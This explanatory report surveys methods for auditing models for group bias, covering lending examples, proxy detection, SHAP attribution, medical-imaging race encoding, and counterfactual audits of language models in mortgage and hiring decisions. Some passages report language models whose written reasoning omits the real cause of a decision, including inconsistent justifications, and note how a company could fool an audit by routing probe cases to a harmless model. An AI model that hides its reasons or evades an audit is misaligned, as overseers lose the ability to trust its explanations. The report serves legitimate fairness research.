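Raw gaps between groups cannot solve this problem, because either a biased test or a real difference in knowledge can produce them. To tell which, an analyst would need some measure of ability from outside the test. But the settlement's basic idea can still be used in a weaker form. Bond, a measurement specialist who opposed its fixed limits, thought developers could reasonably consider group differences when choosing between otherwise equally good questions.

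### What can mislead these tests

The same circularity arises if the lender's record of who repaid is biased. Suppose the lender wrongly recorded a default for 30 of the 120 people in group B who repaid without a long account history. Account history would then seem to predict repayment in group B, with an odds ratio of 2.7 instead of 1. The z-score for the difference between the groups would fall from 3.9 to about 1.9, just below the usual cut-off of 1.96. A biased label can therefore hide a real difference between the groups. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients had a similar weakness.

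Noise in a feature can make its meaning appear to differ between groups when it doesn't. In Khani and Liang's example, described earlier, the outcome depends on a student's true knowledge in the same way in both groups, but the model has only a noisy exam score. Regressing the outcome on that score gives a slope of 1/2 in the higher-scoring group and 1/3 in the lower-scoring group, and the intercepts also differ. An analyst could mistake this for a real difference in what the score means. Noise also makes a single prediction line overpredict for the lower-scoring group, so it may explain part of the SAT pattern.

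Unreliable scores are a problem for matching too, because people with the same observed score may differ in true ability. Zwick (1989), in *When Do Item Response Function and Mantel-Haenszel Definitions of Differential Item Functioning Coincide?*, cites a proof that, under the Rasch model, items that work identically in both groups will pass the Mantel-Haenszel test. That model assumes, among other things, that all items separate strong and weak examinees equally well, but real items often do not.

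Earlier decisions can also distort the comparison, since lenders see repayment only for the people they approve. Suppose the lender's table describes all applicants, but loan officers had refused 100 of the 200 people in group A without a long history. If the officers judged well, they might have refused 60 people who would have defaulted and 40 who would have repaid. Of the 100 they approved, 80% would repay, the same share as in group B. The odds ratio in group A would fall from 6 to 2.25, so the lender would underestimate how much account history matters in that group, and the difference between the groups would no longer be statistically significant.

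Even in a complete sample, leaving out people with missing answers can distort a comparison between groups. Freedle argued in 2003 that the SAT was biased, but Dorans criticises the analysis for calculating success rates only among students who attempted each question. In an example Dorans constructed, 40% of each of two groups answer a late question correctly, but half of one group never reaches it. Leaving those students out raises that group's success rate to 80%, while the other group's stays at 40%. A lender could make the same mistake by dropping applicants with missing values for a feature, if one group has more missing values than the other.

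Small groups make real differences hard to detect. If the invented lender had only 40 borrowers in group B, with the same percentages, the z-score would be 1.9 and the difference would not be significant. On the testing industry's scale, an item is also rated "negligible" when its D is not significantly different from zero, which for a small group may only mean that there were too few people to detect a difference.

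Testing many features creates the opposite risk of flagging differences that aren't real. A lender that tests 300 features across five pairs of groups makes 1,500 comparisons and should expect about 75 false alarms at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required z-score to about 4.15. That cut-off would miss the real difference in account history, which has a z-score of 3.9. Reviewers could instead use a looser cut-off to choose candidates and then check those features in new data.

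### Predicting DIF from the wording

Ordinary DIF tests need answers from hundreds or even thousands of people in each group. Once trained, Maeda and Lu's language models need only an item's wording. The models are versions of DeBERTa, which processes text but does not generate it. Maeda and Lu scored each word's contribution with an attribution method called SHAP. The table shows how accurate the models were on items not used in training, and some of the words they relied on.

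| Groups compared | Average students per item in the first group | Variation in DIF explained | Words linked to items favouring the first group | Words linked to items favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls and boys | 1,323 | 32% | message, evidence | decay, nearest |
| Asian and White | 253 | 20% | spelling, multiplication | read, Karen |
| Hispanic and White | 1,014 | 16% | quotient, equation | underlined, minute |
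| Black and White | 244 | 11% | fraction, decimal | kilograms, John |
| English learners and other students | 438 | 8% | equations | sentence, meaning |
| Native American and White | 166 | 4% | None listed | a |

Small samples probably explain some of the poor results, since they make the measured DIF less precise. But the comparison between Hispanic and White students had almost as many students per item as the one between girls and boys, and the predictions for it were only half as good. An item's wording may contain less information about DIF for some groups. The models' input also left out any images and the reading passages that 37% of the items had.

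The word lists are less stable than the predictions. When Maeda and Lu trained the same kind of model twice from different random starting points, the two sets of word scores had a correlation of only 0.60. Averaging the two sets raised the estimated reliability to 0.75. When they replaced the most influential words, the model's predictions generally changed as expected, especially for words that favoured girls. This is evidence that the word scores describe the model accurately.

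At this accuracy, the models could help item writers choose which questions to review first, but could not replace a trial with students. They may also miss obvious bias, because they learned from items that people had already screened for it. Maeda and Lu had more than 42,000 items, while a lender may have only a few hundred features to learn from, so it would have trouble copying the method.

### Using people's actions to reduce DIF

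Test developers often discard an item that shows DIF. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (Chen, Zhang and Liu, 2025) proposes keeping the item and changing how it counts towards the score. The method uses process data, the record of each action a person takes while solving a problem on a computer.

The idea is that DIF can arise when an item depends on a second trait besides the ability it should measure. An item might reward engagement, for example, and two groups of equally able people might differ in how engaged they are. Nobody observes the second trait directly, so the researchers estimate it in three steps:

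1. Turn each person's sequence of actions into a set of numbers.
2. Find a weighted combination of those numbers that, together with ability, explains the answers so well that adding group membership barely improves the fit.
3. Estimate everyone's ability again, taking this combination into account.

The new scores depend only on people's answers and actions, although the researchers need to know each person's group to choose the weights. They tested the method in simulations and on 13 problem-solving items from a 2012 international survey of adult skills.

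Removing DIF is not enough to show that the new scores are better. A full record of someone's actions usually reveals whether they answered correctly. Including all of it would remove the DIF, but the item would provide little information about ability, so the researchers use a single combination.

That combination can itself become a proxy for group membership. In the simplest version of the method, when the actions predict the answers very accurately, the combination closely follows whatever the actions reveal about group membership after accounting for ability. Adjusting for it could then nearly amount to adjusting scores by group. Chen and colleagues note that actions generally predict group membership poorly, which limits the risk. Developers could check by measuring the combination's proxy capacity and testing whether the new scores predict an outside outcome better in each group.

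## How can an audit trace a disparity to particular features?

The tests described so far measure what a feature reveals or predicts, but not how a particular model uses it. A model may not use a feature that differs widely between groups, or may use another only in combination with other features. For example, a lender might refuse people who have recently moved house only if they also lack a long account history. An auditor therefore has to examine the model as well as the data to explain why the model approves 75% of one group and 25% of another.

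### Parts of a model that stand in for a group

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines a model as having proxy use if the result of one of its intermediate calculations is strongly associated with group membership and also influences the model's decision.

In their examples, a bank decides on home loans partly by zip code. Two zip codes are mostly White and two are mostly Black. A bank that lends only in the two White areas is using zip code in place of race, while a bank that lends in one White area and one Black area uses zip code but not the information it carries about race. A third bank could disguise its use of race by lending only to people who are keen to borrow in the White areas and only to people who are not keen in the Black areas. If half the people in every area are keen, approval rates are equal and comparing them would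 not reveal the disguise, but the model still sorts applicants by area, and so largely by race, before it decides.

Datta and colleagues measure both conditions on scales from 0 to 1. Association is the mutual information between the result of the calculation and the group, divided by the total uncertainty about both. It is high only if each predicts the other. Influence is the chance that the decision about a person changes when the auditor replaces that person's result with the result for someone else chosen at random. The invented lender approves only people with a long account history. That rule has an association of 0.08 with group membership and an influence of 0.455, the chance that two random borrowers differ in account history. Whether this counts as proxy use depends on the thresholds the auditor chooses.

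The detection program calculates both numbers for every part of a model and passes anything above the thresholds to a person, who decides whether the use is justified. In a decision tree trained on the Adult data without sex as a feature, the first question stood out. It was about relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife". In a tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the whole model's association with sex was only 0.005, but the association for its first question, whether the applicant was unemployed, was 0.020. A lender could probably justify that question, but an audit of the final decisions alone would have been less likely to flag it.

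This method needs access to the model's code, and someone who knows how the method works could write a program that evades it. The number of parts to check can also grow exponentially. Because the method mostly examines one part at a time, it can miss many weak proxies that together have a strong influence.

### Proxies spread across many features

Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, solved much of this problem for one kind of model. A linear regression multiplies each feature X by a weight β and adds up the results. Yeom and colleagues define a component of the model as any sum that includes between none and all of each term:

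P = α₁β₁X₁ + α₂β₂X₂ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, where every α is between 0 and 1.

A component's association is its squared correlation with group membership. Its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

There are infinitely many components, so a program cannot check them one by one. The researchers treat each term as an arrow. A longer arrow means the term varies more, and a smaller angle between two arrows means a stronger correlation. All components with a strong enough association lie inside a cone around the arrow for group membership, so the task is to find the longest arrow in the cone. That is still hard, so the researchers use a simpler version that replaces the arrow's length with a quantity that is never smaller. In their tests, a computer solved this version in under a second. If the simpler search finds nothing above the threshold, the model has no proxy.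 If it finds something, the result may be a false alarm, because the search generally overestimated influence by a factor of three or four.

The researchers first examined the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the model behind it, so they trained a linear regression to imitate its scores for 290,085 people. They found only weak proxies for race. No component with an association of at least 0.05 (a correlation of about 0.22) had an influence above 0.03. Much of the proxy use came from gang membership, which the researchers thought an auditor might accept as a plausible cause of involvement in violence. These results are fairly reassuring, but the regression explained only about 80% of the variation in the real scores, so the real model could contain proxies that the regression missed.

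The researchers found much stronger proxies in a model that predicted violent crime in 1,994 US communities. They measured race as the difference between the percentages of Black and White residents. The strongest single feature had an association with race of 0.73, but a combination of 58 of the 90 features reached 0.85, with an influence of 0.34. Exempting any one feature made little difference, because the others could form a proxy nearly as strong.

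Both methods search inside the model, and neither was built for large neural networks. A later paper, *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025), uses formal logic and background knowledge to identify unjustified proxies in a single decision, and compares people from different groups who have the same aptitude for the task. The paper demonstrates this approach only on examples from a German credit dataset. Attribution methods apply more widely, since many need only the ability to feed cases into a model and see its outputs.

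### Dividing a gap among features

SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses the Shapley value. This is a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In an audit, the features are the players and the gap between groups can be the payoff. The auditor switches the features on one at a time, records how much each one changes the gap, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

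Suppose the invented lender now approves people only if they have both a long account history and a steady job. As before, 75% of group A and 25% of group B have a long history. 60% of group A and 80% of group B have a steady job. The two features are independent within each group. To switch a feature off, the auditor replaces each person's value with the value of a randomly chosen borrower.

| Features switched on | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Gap in percentage points |
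|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Account history | 48% | 16% | 32 |
| Steady job | 39% | 52% | −13 |
| Both | 45% | 20% | 25 |

Switching on account history widens the gap by 32 points if it comes first and 38 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 35 points. Switching on steady job narrows the gap by 13 points if it comes first and 7 if it comes second, so its share is −10 points. The two shares add up to the actual gap of 25 points.

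*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) adds a statistical test of whether a feature contributes significantly to the gap, and takes a majority vote across five related attribution methods. According to most of the methods, in the Census Income (Adult) data, age and weekly working hours penalised women and marital status penalised men.

A feature can account for a large share of the gap without being unfair. Under the lender's original rule, the entire 50-point gap in approvals comes from account history, and it still would if account history predicted repayment equally well in both groups. Looking only at good payers and dividing the approval gap between features would not show whether account history is unfair either, since that gap is 57 points in the original example and would still be 48 points if account history worked equally well for both groups. The auditor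 still needs the tests of differential prediction from the previous section.

Attribution also doesn't show where a disparity began. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, imagine loan clerks who set interest rates by salary and race. A model trained on their decisions but not given race uses zip code instead. SHAP would correctly attribute the model's racial gap to zip code, but the disparity began in the labels, because the clerks used race and never used zip code.

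Comparing averages can also hide differences between groups. An early version of the method, by Lundberg (2020), compares each feature's average SHAP value in the two groups. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) shows that equal averages are neither necessary nor sufficient for the groups to receive the same predictions overall. Two features can have large effects that cancel out. Two groups can also have the same average score while one group's scores are more spread out, so more of its members pass a high threshold. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes a more detailed audit that could show, for example, at which income levels a model treats men and women most differently.

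### When attribution names the wrong feature

If two features carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one. For example, if zip code and income bracket were perfectly correlated, a model could put all its weight on zip code, all on income or some on each, and make the same predictions. Small random choices during training might determine which happens.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when two features are collinear and about equally useful, an audit of a single model with SHAP flags the proxy about half the time. In its lending example, zip code is the third most important feature in one model but falls to eighth when the lender retrains the model from a different random starting point. The same rejected applicant could also receive different reasons under two versions of a model, such as insufficient income and too much debt relative to income. The paper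 proposes training many models and using the ranking they agree on.

This result mainly matters when a lender retrains its model. An auditor may still be able to find out which of the two features a particular model uses. But a lender whose model passed an audit this year could not assume that next year's version would rely on the same features, even if it were trained on similar data and equally accurate.

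Correlated features can also make a protected attribute look harmless. *FairLint-DL* (2026), a tool for programmers, trained a neural network on the Adult data with race as a feature. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010, yet one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the other's rate. The tool's developers attribute this to proxy features. That is plausible, but recorded incomes also differ by race in the data, so the gap alone does not show that the model inferred race from other features.

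There is little direct evidence on how often attribution identifies the right feature in a real audit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) reports that attribution size failed to identify which hiring decisions had changed. Its own method alters the features that act as proxies and checks whether the decision changes. This requires someone to first separate the proxies from the legitimate qualifications, which is often what an audit is supposed to do.

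A dishonest company could also manipulate the results. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) points out that methods that see only a model's outputs cannot detect whether the company has given the auditor a different model from the one it uses. Switching features off creates unusual cases, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of account history, which a company could recognise and send to a harmless model. Checking the model's answers against a record of real decisions would make such substitution harder. The same survey warns that explanations can be less stable for minority groups, because there are fewer similar people in the data.

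### Searching for subgroups

An auditor may not know in advance which people a feature affects differently. The feature importance disparity, which an earlier section introduced, compares a feature's importance in a subgroup with its importance in the whole dataset. Checking a few subgroups is easy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 16 yes-or-no attributes, each of which a subgroup can require, exclude or ignore, there are about 43 million possible subgroups. Chang and colleagues therefore developed an automated search:

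1. Train a model and calculate how much a chosen feature contributed to each person's prediction.
2. Find a weighted combination of protected attributes, such as age, race and sex, that picks out people with unusually high contributions.
3. Penalise the subgroup if it is too large or too small, adjust the penalty and search again, for up to 5,000 rounds.
4. Repeat the search for unusually low contributions, and then for every other feature.
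5. Measure the disparity again in data that the search did not use.

The researchers tested the search on four datasets with several measures of feature importance. The table shows the largest disparities they found with SHAP in three of the datasets.

| Data | People | Outcome predicted | Feature | Average SHAP value overall | Average in the subgroup | Subgroup's share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
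| Portuguese students | 395 | Mathematics grade | Absences | −0.15 | −2.1 | 2% |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | Reoffending within two years | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | 4% |
| Folktables (Michigan) | 50,008 | Income above $50,000 | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | 3% |

The fourth dataset covered 30,488 people whom a bank had contacted about opening an account. In all four datasets, only a handful of features had large disparities, so a reviewer would have few to investigate. Results for some subgroups also differed greatly from the overall results. In the COMPAS subgroup, the model predicted reoffending 37 percentage points more often than overall, and its false positive rate was 40 points higher. A search over one attribute at a time found disparities of similar size in about half the cases, so the more complicated search is not always necessary.

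Ratios of feature importance can exaggerate the difference between a subgroup and the whole population. Chang and colleagues report that age was 225 times as important in one Folktables subgroup as in the whole population, according to an attribution method called LIME. But age's positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled out across the population, and dividing by an average close to zero produces a huge ratio even if the difference is modest.

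A disparity in average SHAP values may also mean only that the subgroup has unusual values of the feature. For the lender's original rule, the average contribution of account history is 40 points lower in group B than overall, because fewer people in group B have a long history. If long histories were equally common in both groups, the disparity would be zero, even though account history would still be useless for predicting repayment in group B. Another version of the measure fits a separate linear regression in the subgroup and compares the slopes. It would find a disparity of 21 points in the first case and 24 in the second, so it is better for finding differential prediction.

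Searching through so many subgroups will turn up some large disparities by chance. Measuring them again in new data helps, but not much when a subgroup is tiny. The researchers held back half of the student data for this check, so a subgroup of 2% had only about four students in that half.

To test whether the search would report a disparity where none existed, Chang and colleagues created 4,000 artificial people for whom every feature worked the same way. The largest disparity it found was 0.13. They then made one feature count 50 times as much for older Hispanic people, about 13% of the population. This time the search found disparities of 27.1 for being Hispanic, 10.6 for age and 1.8 for the altered feature, and the next largest was 0.03. The top subgroup included 64% of the affected people. The search therefore clearly identified the right part of the data, but it ranked the altered feature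 only third.

### Where two groups diverge

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, start from the outcome instead of a model's importance scores. Their method, DiffSub, looks for people from two groups who have similar features but different outcomes. The result is a readable rule, such as an age range combined with a level of education. DiffSub chooses the rule that maximises

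G × E − λC.

G is larger when the rule covers more of both groups. Among people who fit the rule, E measures how much outcomes differ between the groups, and C measures how much the outcome still depends on the features. A large C suggests that the groups' outcomes may differ only because their members have different features. The auditor uses λ to set how heavily to penalise a large C.

On the invented lender's repayment records, this formula would select people without a long account history, of whom 80% repaid in group B and 60% in group A. An ordinary subgroup search compares a subgroup with everyone else, so it could select the same people without revealing that their repayment rates differ between the two groups.

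Xu and Vreeken found a similar contrast in records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals. An ordinary search selected patients under 74 without certain serious conditions, among whom both men and women had low death rates. DiffSub selected non-Black patients with diabetes but without high blood pressure or cerebrovascular disease, among whom men died considerably more often than women. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for further study.

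The penalty for C more than halved DiffSub's error, from 3.77 to 1.73, on a partly simulated benchmark for estimating treatment effects. A less interpretable method had an error of 1.19. DiffSub can also compare two models' prediction errors. In the Adult data, it found a subgroup with medium to high capital gains and no doctorate for which a simple model was wrong 20% of the time and a more flexible one 3%. An auditor could use the same search to compare a single model's errors for two demographic groups, though Xu and Vreeken did not test this.

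### Disputed causes

If C is zero, a difference that DiffSub finds can represent a direct effect of group membership on the outcome, but only if the data include every relevant cause, because an unrecorded difference between the groups could produce the same pattern. The interpretation also depends on a causal graph, a diagram of what affects what, and people may disagree about the graph.

Even a simple experiment on a model can require such a graph. Openja, Laberge and Khomh (2023), in *Detection and Evaluation of bias-inducing Features in Machine learning*, swap the values of a feature and measure how much the model's predictions change. To estimate a feature's total effect, they also change the other features that it influences. For example, an auditor who changes an applicant's age from 60 to 22 should probably also shorten the account history, because age limits how long someone can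 have held an account. It is less obvious whether the auditor should also change the applicant's income, occupation or neighbourhood, and by how much.

People can also agree on the graph and disagree about which effects are fair. Grabowicz and colleagues give the example of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men but tended to apply to departments that admitted fewer people. An auditor who accepts the choice of department as a legitimate reason would consider much of the gap explained, while one who thinks women were steered towards those departments would count that same part of the gap as a problem. Both could calculate the gap correctly, and they could not resolve their disagreement from the admissions records alone.

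## How are such features found in models that read text and images?

A lender's table has named columns, such as "account history", that a reviewer can question and a statistician can test, but an X-ray has no such columns. An image model starts with the brightness of tens of thousands of pixels, and a language model starts with a string of words and word fragments. Both pass their input through many layers of calculation, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new numbers called activations. Training adjusts these calculations to reduce the model's errors, and some patterns in the activations come to correspond to things that help with the task, such as the size of a heart or the seniority of a job title.

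These patterns are the model's features, although nobody chose or named them. A feature is usually a weighted sum of many activations, called a direction, rather than a single activation. The sum rises when the feature is present. Attribution methods can highlight the pixels or words that affected an output, but auditors need other methods to determine whether the model used a highlighted patch of lung to detect disease or age.

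| Method | What the auditor does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Changing one detail | Gives the model two versions of an input that differ in one respect | The detail changes the output |
| Probing | Trains a simple second model, called a probe, to predict people's group from the activations | The activations contain information about the group |
| Erasing or steering | Removes or strengthens that information inside the model and runs it again | The output depends on the information |

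### Race in medical images

Radiologists widely believed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using nine sets of X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The AUC was 0.94 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. It stayed above 0.9 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

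The researchers could not work out how the networks predicted race. Body mass index alone predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference. The networks usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They still predicted race from some images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not recognise them as X-rays. Developers therefore can't expect to remove information about race by masking part of the image.

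*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a different result for heart ultrasound. Models could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos, including videos from other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well between institutions. The experiments suggest that the models predicted race from other characteristics that differed between racial groups in the data. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of such characteristics could explain part of their own result.

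### Do diagnostic models use this information?

Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks specifically to predict race. A network trained to find disease might ignore the same information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, checked this with probes. For each disease model, they followed three steps:

1. Keep the model's calculations fixed and record the activations in the last layer before its prediction.
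2. Train a probe to predict each patient's age group, race or sex from those activations.
3. Measure the probe's AUC on other patients.

This AUC measures the proxy capacity of all the model's learned features together, much as Ceccon and colleagues' group-predicting models did for named columns.

The activations contained a lot of information about all three attributes. Yang and colleagues also trained thousands of versions of the models with different settings. Versions that encoded more about an attribute tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the error was calling a sick patient healthy, and 0.71 for race when the error was missing fluid around the lungs.

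A correlation of this kind doesn't prove that the models based their predictions on age or race, because the same training setting could increase both the encoding and the gap. Other evidence suggests that a model's encoding of demographic information is a poor guide to whether it uses that information. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) compared several general-purpose image models on medical images and found that the strength of the encoding did not predict how much a model relied on it. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) points to earlier studies in which single-disease X-ray models encoded race about as strongly as a model trained on everyday photographs. If learning to diagnose disease had led the X-ray models to use race as a shortcut, they would probably have encoded it more strongly than the photograph model did.

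Gaps between groups can also arise when a model recognises disease equally well in each group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models in two hospitals that record race. Within each hospital, no model had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But every model used one cut-off score for everybody, and the rate of false alarms at that cut-off often differed by race. The difference was significant for 107 models in one hospital (a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 images without the disease) and for 54 models in the other (a median of 6).

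This happens when one group's scores are higher overall. Sick patients still rank above healthy ones within the group, but more of the healthy ones cross the cut-off. The pattern appeared even when the researchers used an image network with random settings and trained only the final step, so it does not depend on a learned race feature. They suggest checking the cut-off for each group before retraining a model, though they did not test whether changing it would help.

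### Removing the information, and moving to a new hospital

Yang and colleagues tried several training methods meant to prevent shortcuts. One trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the disease model's activations, and penalises the disease model whenever the second network succeeds. These methods worked well in the hospital that supplied the training data. The rate at which ordinary models missed enlarged hearts differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults, and the best of the methods closed this gap with little loss in AUC. For some tasks, however, calibration differed more between groups in the fairer models.

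The improvement did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and demographic attribute that the researchers examined, models that were fairer in the original hospital tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship was weak. One model had almost no gap between men and women where it was trained, but in a new hospital it labeled sick women healthy 3.2 percentage points more often than sick men.

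Removing group information still helped on average. When the researchers chose the model whose activations contained the least information about demographic group, the gaps between groups in new hospitals were smaller than when they chose the model with the smallest gap on the original data. A hospital would still need to test the model on its own patients.

Developers can also erase group information from a trained image model. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) used LEACE, which alters a model's activations so that no linear probe can recover an attribute from the data used to fit LEACE. They erased age, sex and race from two models' activations, then trained small neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays. The first three rows of the table show how much more often the networks called sick patients healthy in each group than in the largest group for the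 same attribute.

| Measure | BiomedCLIP, before and after | RAD-DINO, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for patients under 40 | 16.7 and 5.4 points | 13.6 and 10.1 points |
| Gap for patients aged 40 to 60 | 8.6 and 3.5 points | 6.9 and 5.1 points |
| Gap for Black patients | 9.5 and 4.4 points | 10.6 and 9.6 points |
| AUC of a flexible probe for sex | 0.91 and 0.79 | 0.998 and 0.994 |

The age gaps shrank, while diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The change for Black patients is uncertain because its confidence interval for BiomedCLIP included zero. Patients over 80 did worse under BiomedCLIP, going from 2.7 points below the comparison group to 3.5 points above it.

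The last row shows that the erasure was incomplete. LEACE removes only information that can be recovered with a weighted sum, and a more flexible probe could still identify sex almost perfectly in RAD-DINO. The diagnostic networks were also flexible, so in principle they could have used the same information. A crude definition of the attribute also leaves information behind. *Shortcut or Overlap?* erased whether patients were over 60 from one model of eye images, but their exact age could still be partly recovered.

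### An audit of language models for mortgages

An auditor who can't see inside a model can still change one detail of the input and compare the outputs. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) did this with real mortgage applications from 2023 that lenders in five US states had denied, all from neighbourhoods with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population. The researchers paired each neighbourhood with a mostly White one in the same metropolitan area whose relative income was within 10%. They made a second version of each application with the mostly White neighbourhood's figures, leaving the applicant's income, loan and debts unchanged.

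The prompt did not mention the applicant's race but gave the neighbourhood's minority population as a percentage. Four open models approved or denied both versions of 8,373 applications and chose reasons for each denial from nine standard codes. Each model did this under four sets of instructions, for a total of 267,936 decisions. The table shows the results without any instruction against bias, across 15 combinations of state and group. The last column covers only applications that the model denied in both versions.

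| Model | Average extra denials for the minority neighbourhood | Combinations with significantly more denials | Combinations with significantly more reasons per denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 points | 15 | 14 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 points | 13 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 points | 11 | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 points | 2 | 12 |

The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the same applications listed a White neighbourhood. Mistral-7B's decisions were almost equal for the two versions, but its reasons differed. When it denied both versions of an application from these New York neighbourhoods, it gave the reason "other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, for 51.3% of the Hispanic versions and 7.7% of the White ones.

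Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Credit history appeared more often in the finance model's reasons for minority neighbourhoods in seven combinations, although the prompt contained no credit history. Poor collateral appeared more often in the reasons from three of the models, although the loan was the same size relative to the property's value. The models' reasons also overlapped little with the real lenders' reasons. For every model except Qwen2.5-7B, the overlap was usually slightly smaller for the minority version, the one the lender had seen.

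Instructions against bias had mixed effects on the average gap in denials.

| Instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 points | 8.8 points | 4.1 points |
| Ignore the neighbourhood's make-up | 5.6 points | 8.2 points | 4.6 points |
| Act as a fair lending examiner | 14.1 points | 9.7 points | 3.8 points |

A general instruction to be fair and obey the law raised Qwen2.5-7B's gap to 6.8 points. It also made the reasons vaguer. Across all four models, minority versions received "other" significantly more often in 35 of 60 combinations, up from 20.

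The audit is good evidence that the neighbourhood figures changed these models' decisions, but the size of the effect in real lending could be quite different. The models are small, and lenders would probably use larger ones. Without a credit score, the models may have given the neighbourhood more weight. The paired neighbourhoods could also differ slightly in income, which may explain part of the gap. The audit also did not use the models' usual chat formats, which may have weakened the instructions against bias.

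### When a model's explanation leaves out the cause

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor might hope to find any reliance on race there. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built an automated search for influences that the written reasoning leaves out:

1. A language model reads a sample of applications and proposes details that might affect the decision.
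2. It writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the detail and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and a statistical test checks whether changed decisions favour one version.
4. Another language model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. The search drops any detail that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of these cases.

The researchers ran the search on seven models from 2025, for hiring, loans and university admissions. They found unmentioned effects of gender and race, usually of 2 to 6 percentage points, all favouring women or minority applicants. They also found effects they had not set out to look for. Two models approved more loans when the application used formal language or suggested good English, which could disadvantage immigrants.

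In one example, the search added a sentence about religion to a loan application. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one version and rejected the other. It justified the approval by calling the debt-to-income ratio acceptable, and the rejection by calling the same ratio too high. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested the search by giving a model secret instructions to favour certain applicants. The search detected 85% of these planted biases. But it can find only details that the first language model proposes, and it can't determine whether a detail is a legitimate reason for a decision. Rewriting an application may also change more than the intended detail.

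### Neutralising race and gender in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed details in the prompt and also intervened inside the model. They gave language models real résumés, changed the names to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate, and asked whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were close to zero. Adding a real company's name, location and description of its culture produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. For Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points.

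The researchers examined Claude 4 Sonnet's written reasoning on 63 résumés where its decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and found no mention of either.

They then edited the activations of four open models. At each layer, the procedure for race was as follows, and the procedure for gender was the same:

1. Average the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people.
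2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result to get a direction, u, that separates the groups.
3. Find the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. Whenever the model runs, move every set of activations, v, to that midpoint.

The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is the position of v along the direction. If the average positions were 2 for one group and 6 for the other, every candidate would end up at 4. Anything the activations encode at right angles to u stays the same. Simply deleting the direction would put everyone at 0 instead, and when the researchers tried this, it severely impaired the Gemma 3 models.

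Moving candidates to the midpoint reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all of them. The researchers had found the directions using a separate set of artificial texts, so the method did not depend on the résumés they tested. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in an alumni group from a historically Black college. The method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

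These gaps run in the opposite direction to racial discrimination by human employers. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, found gaps in the same direction across 29 models and 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

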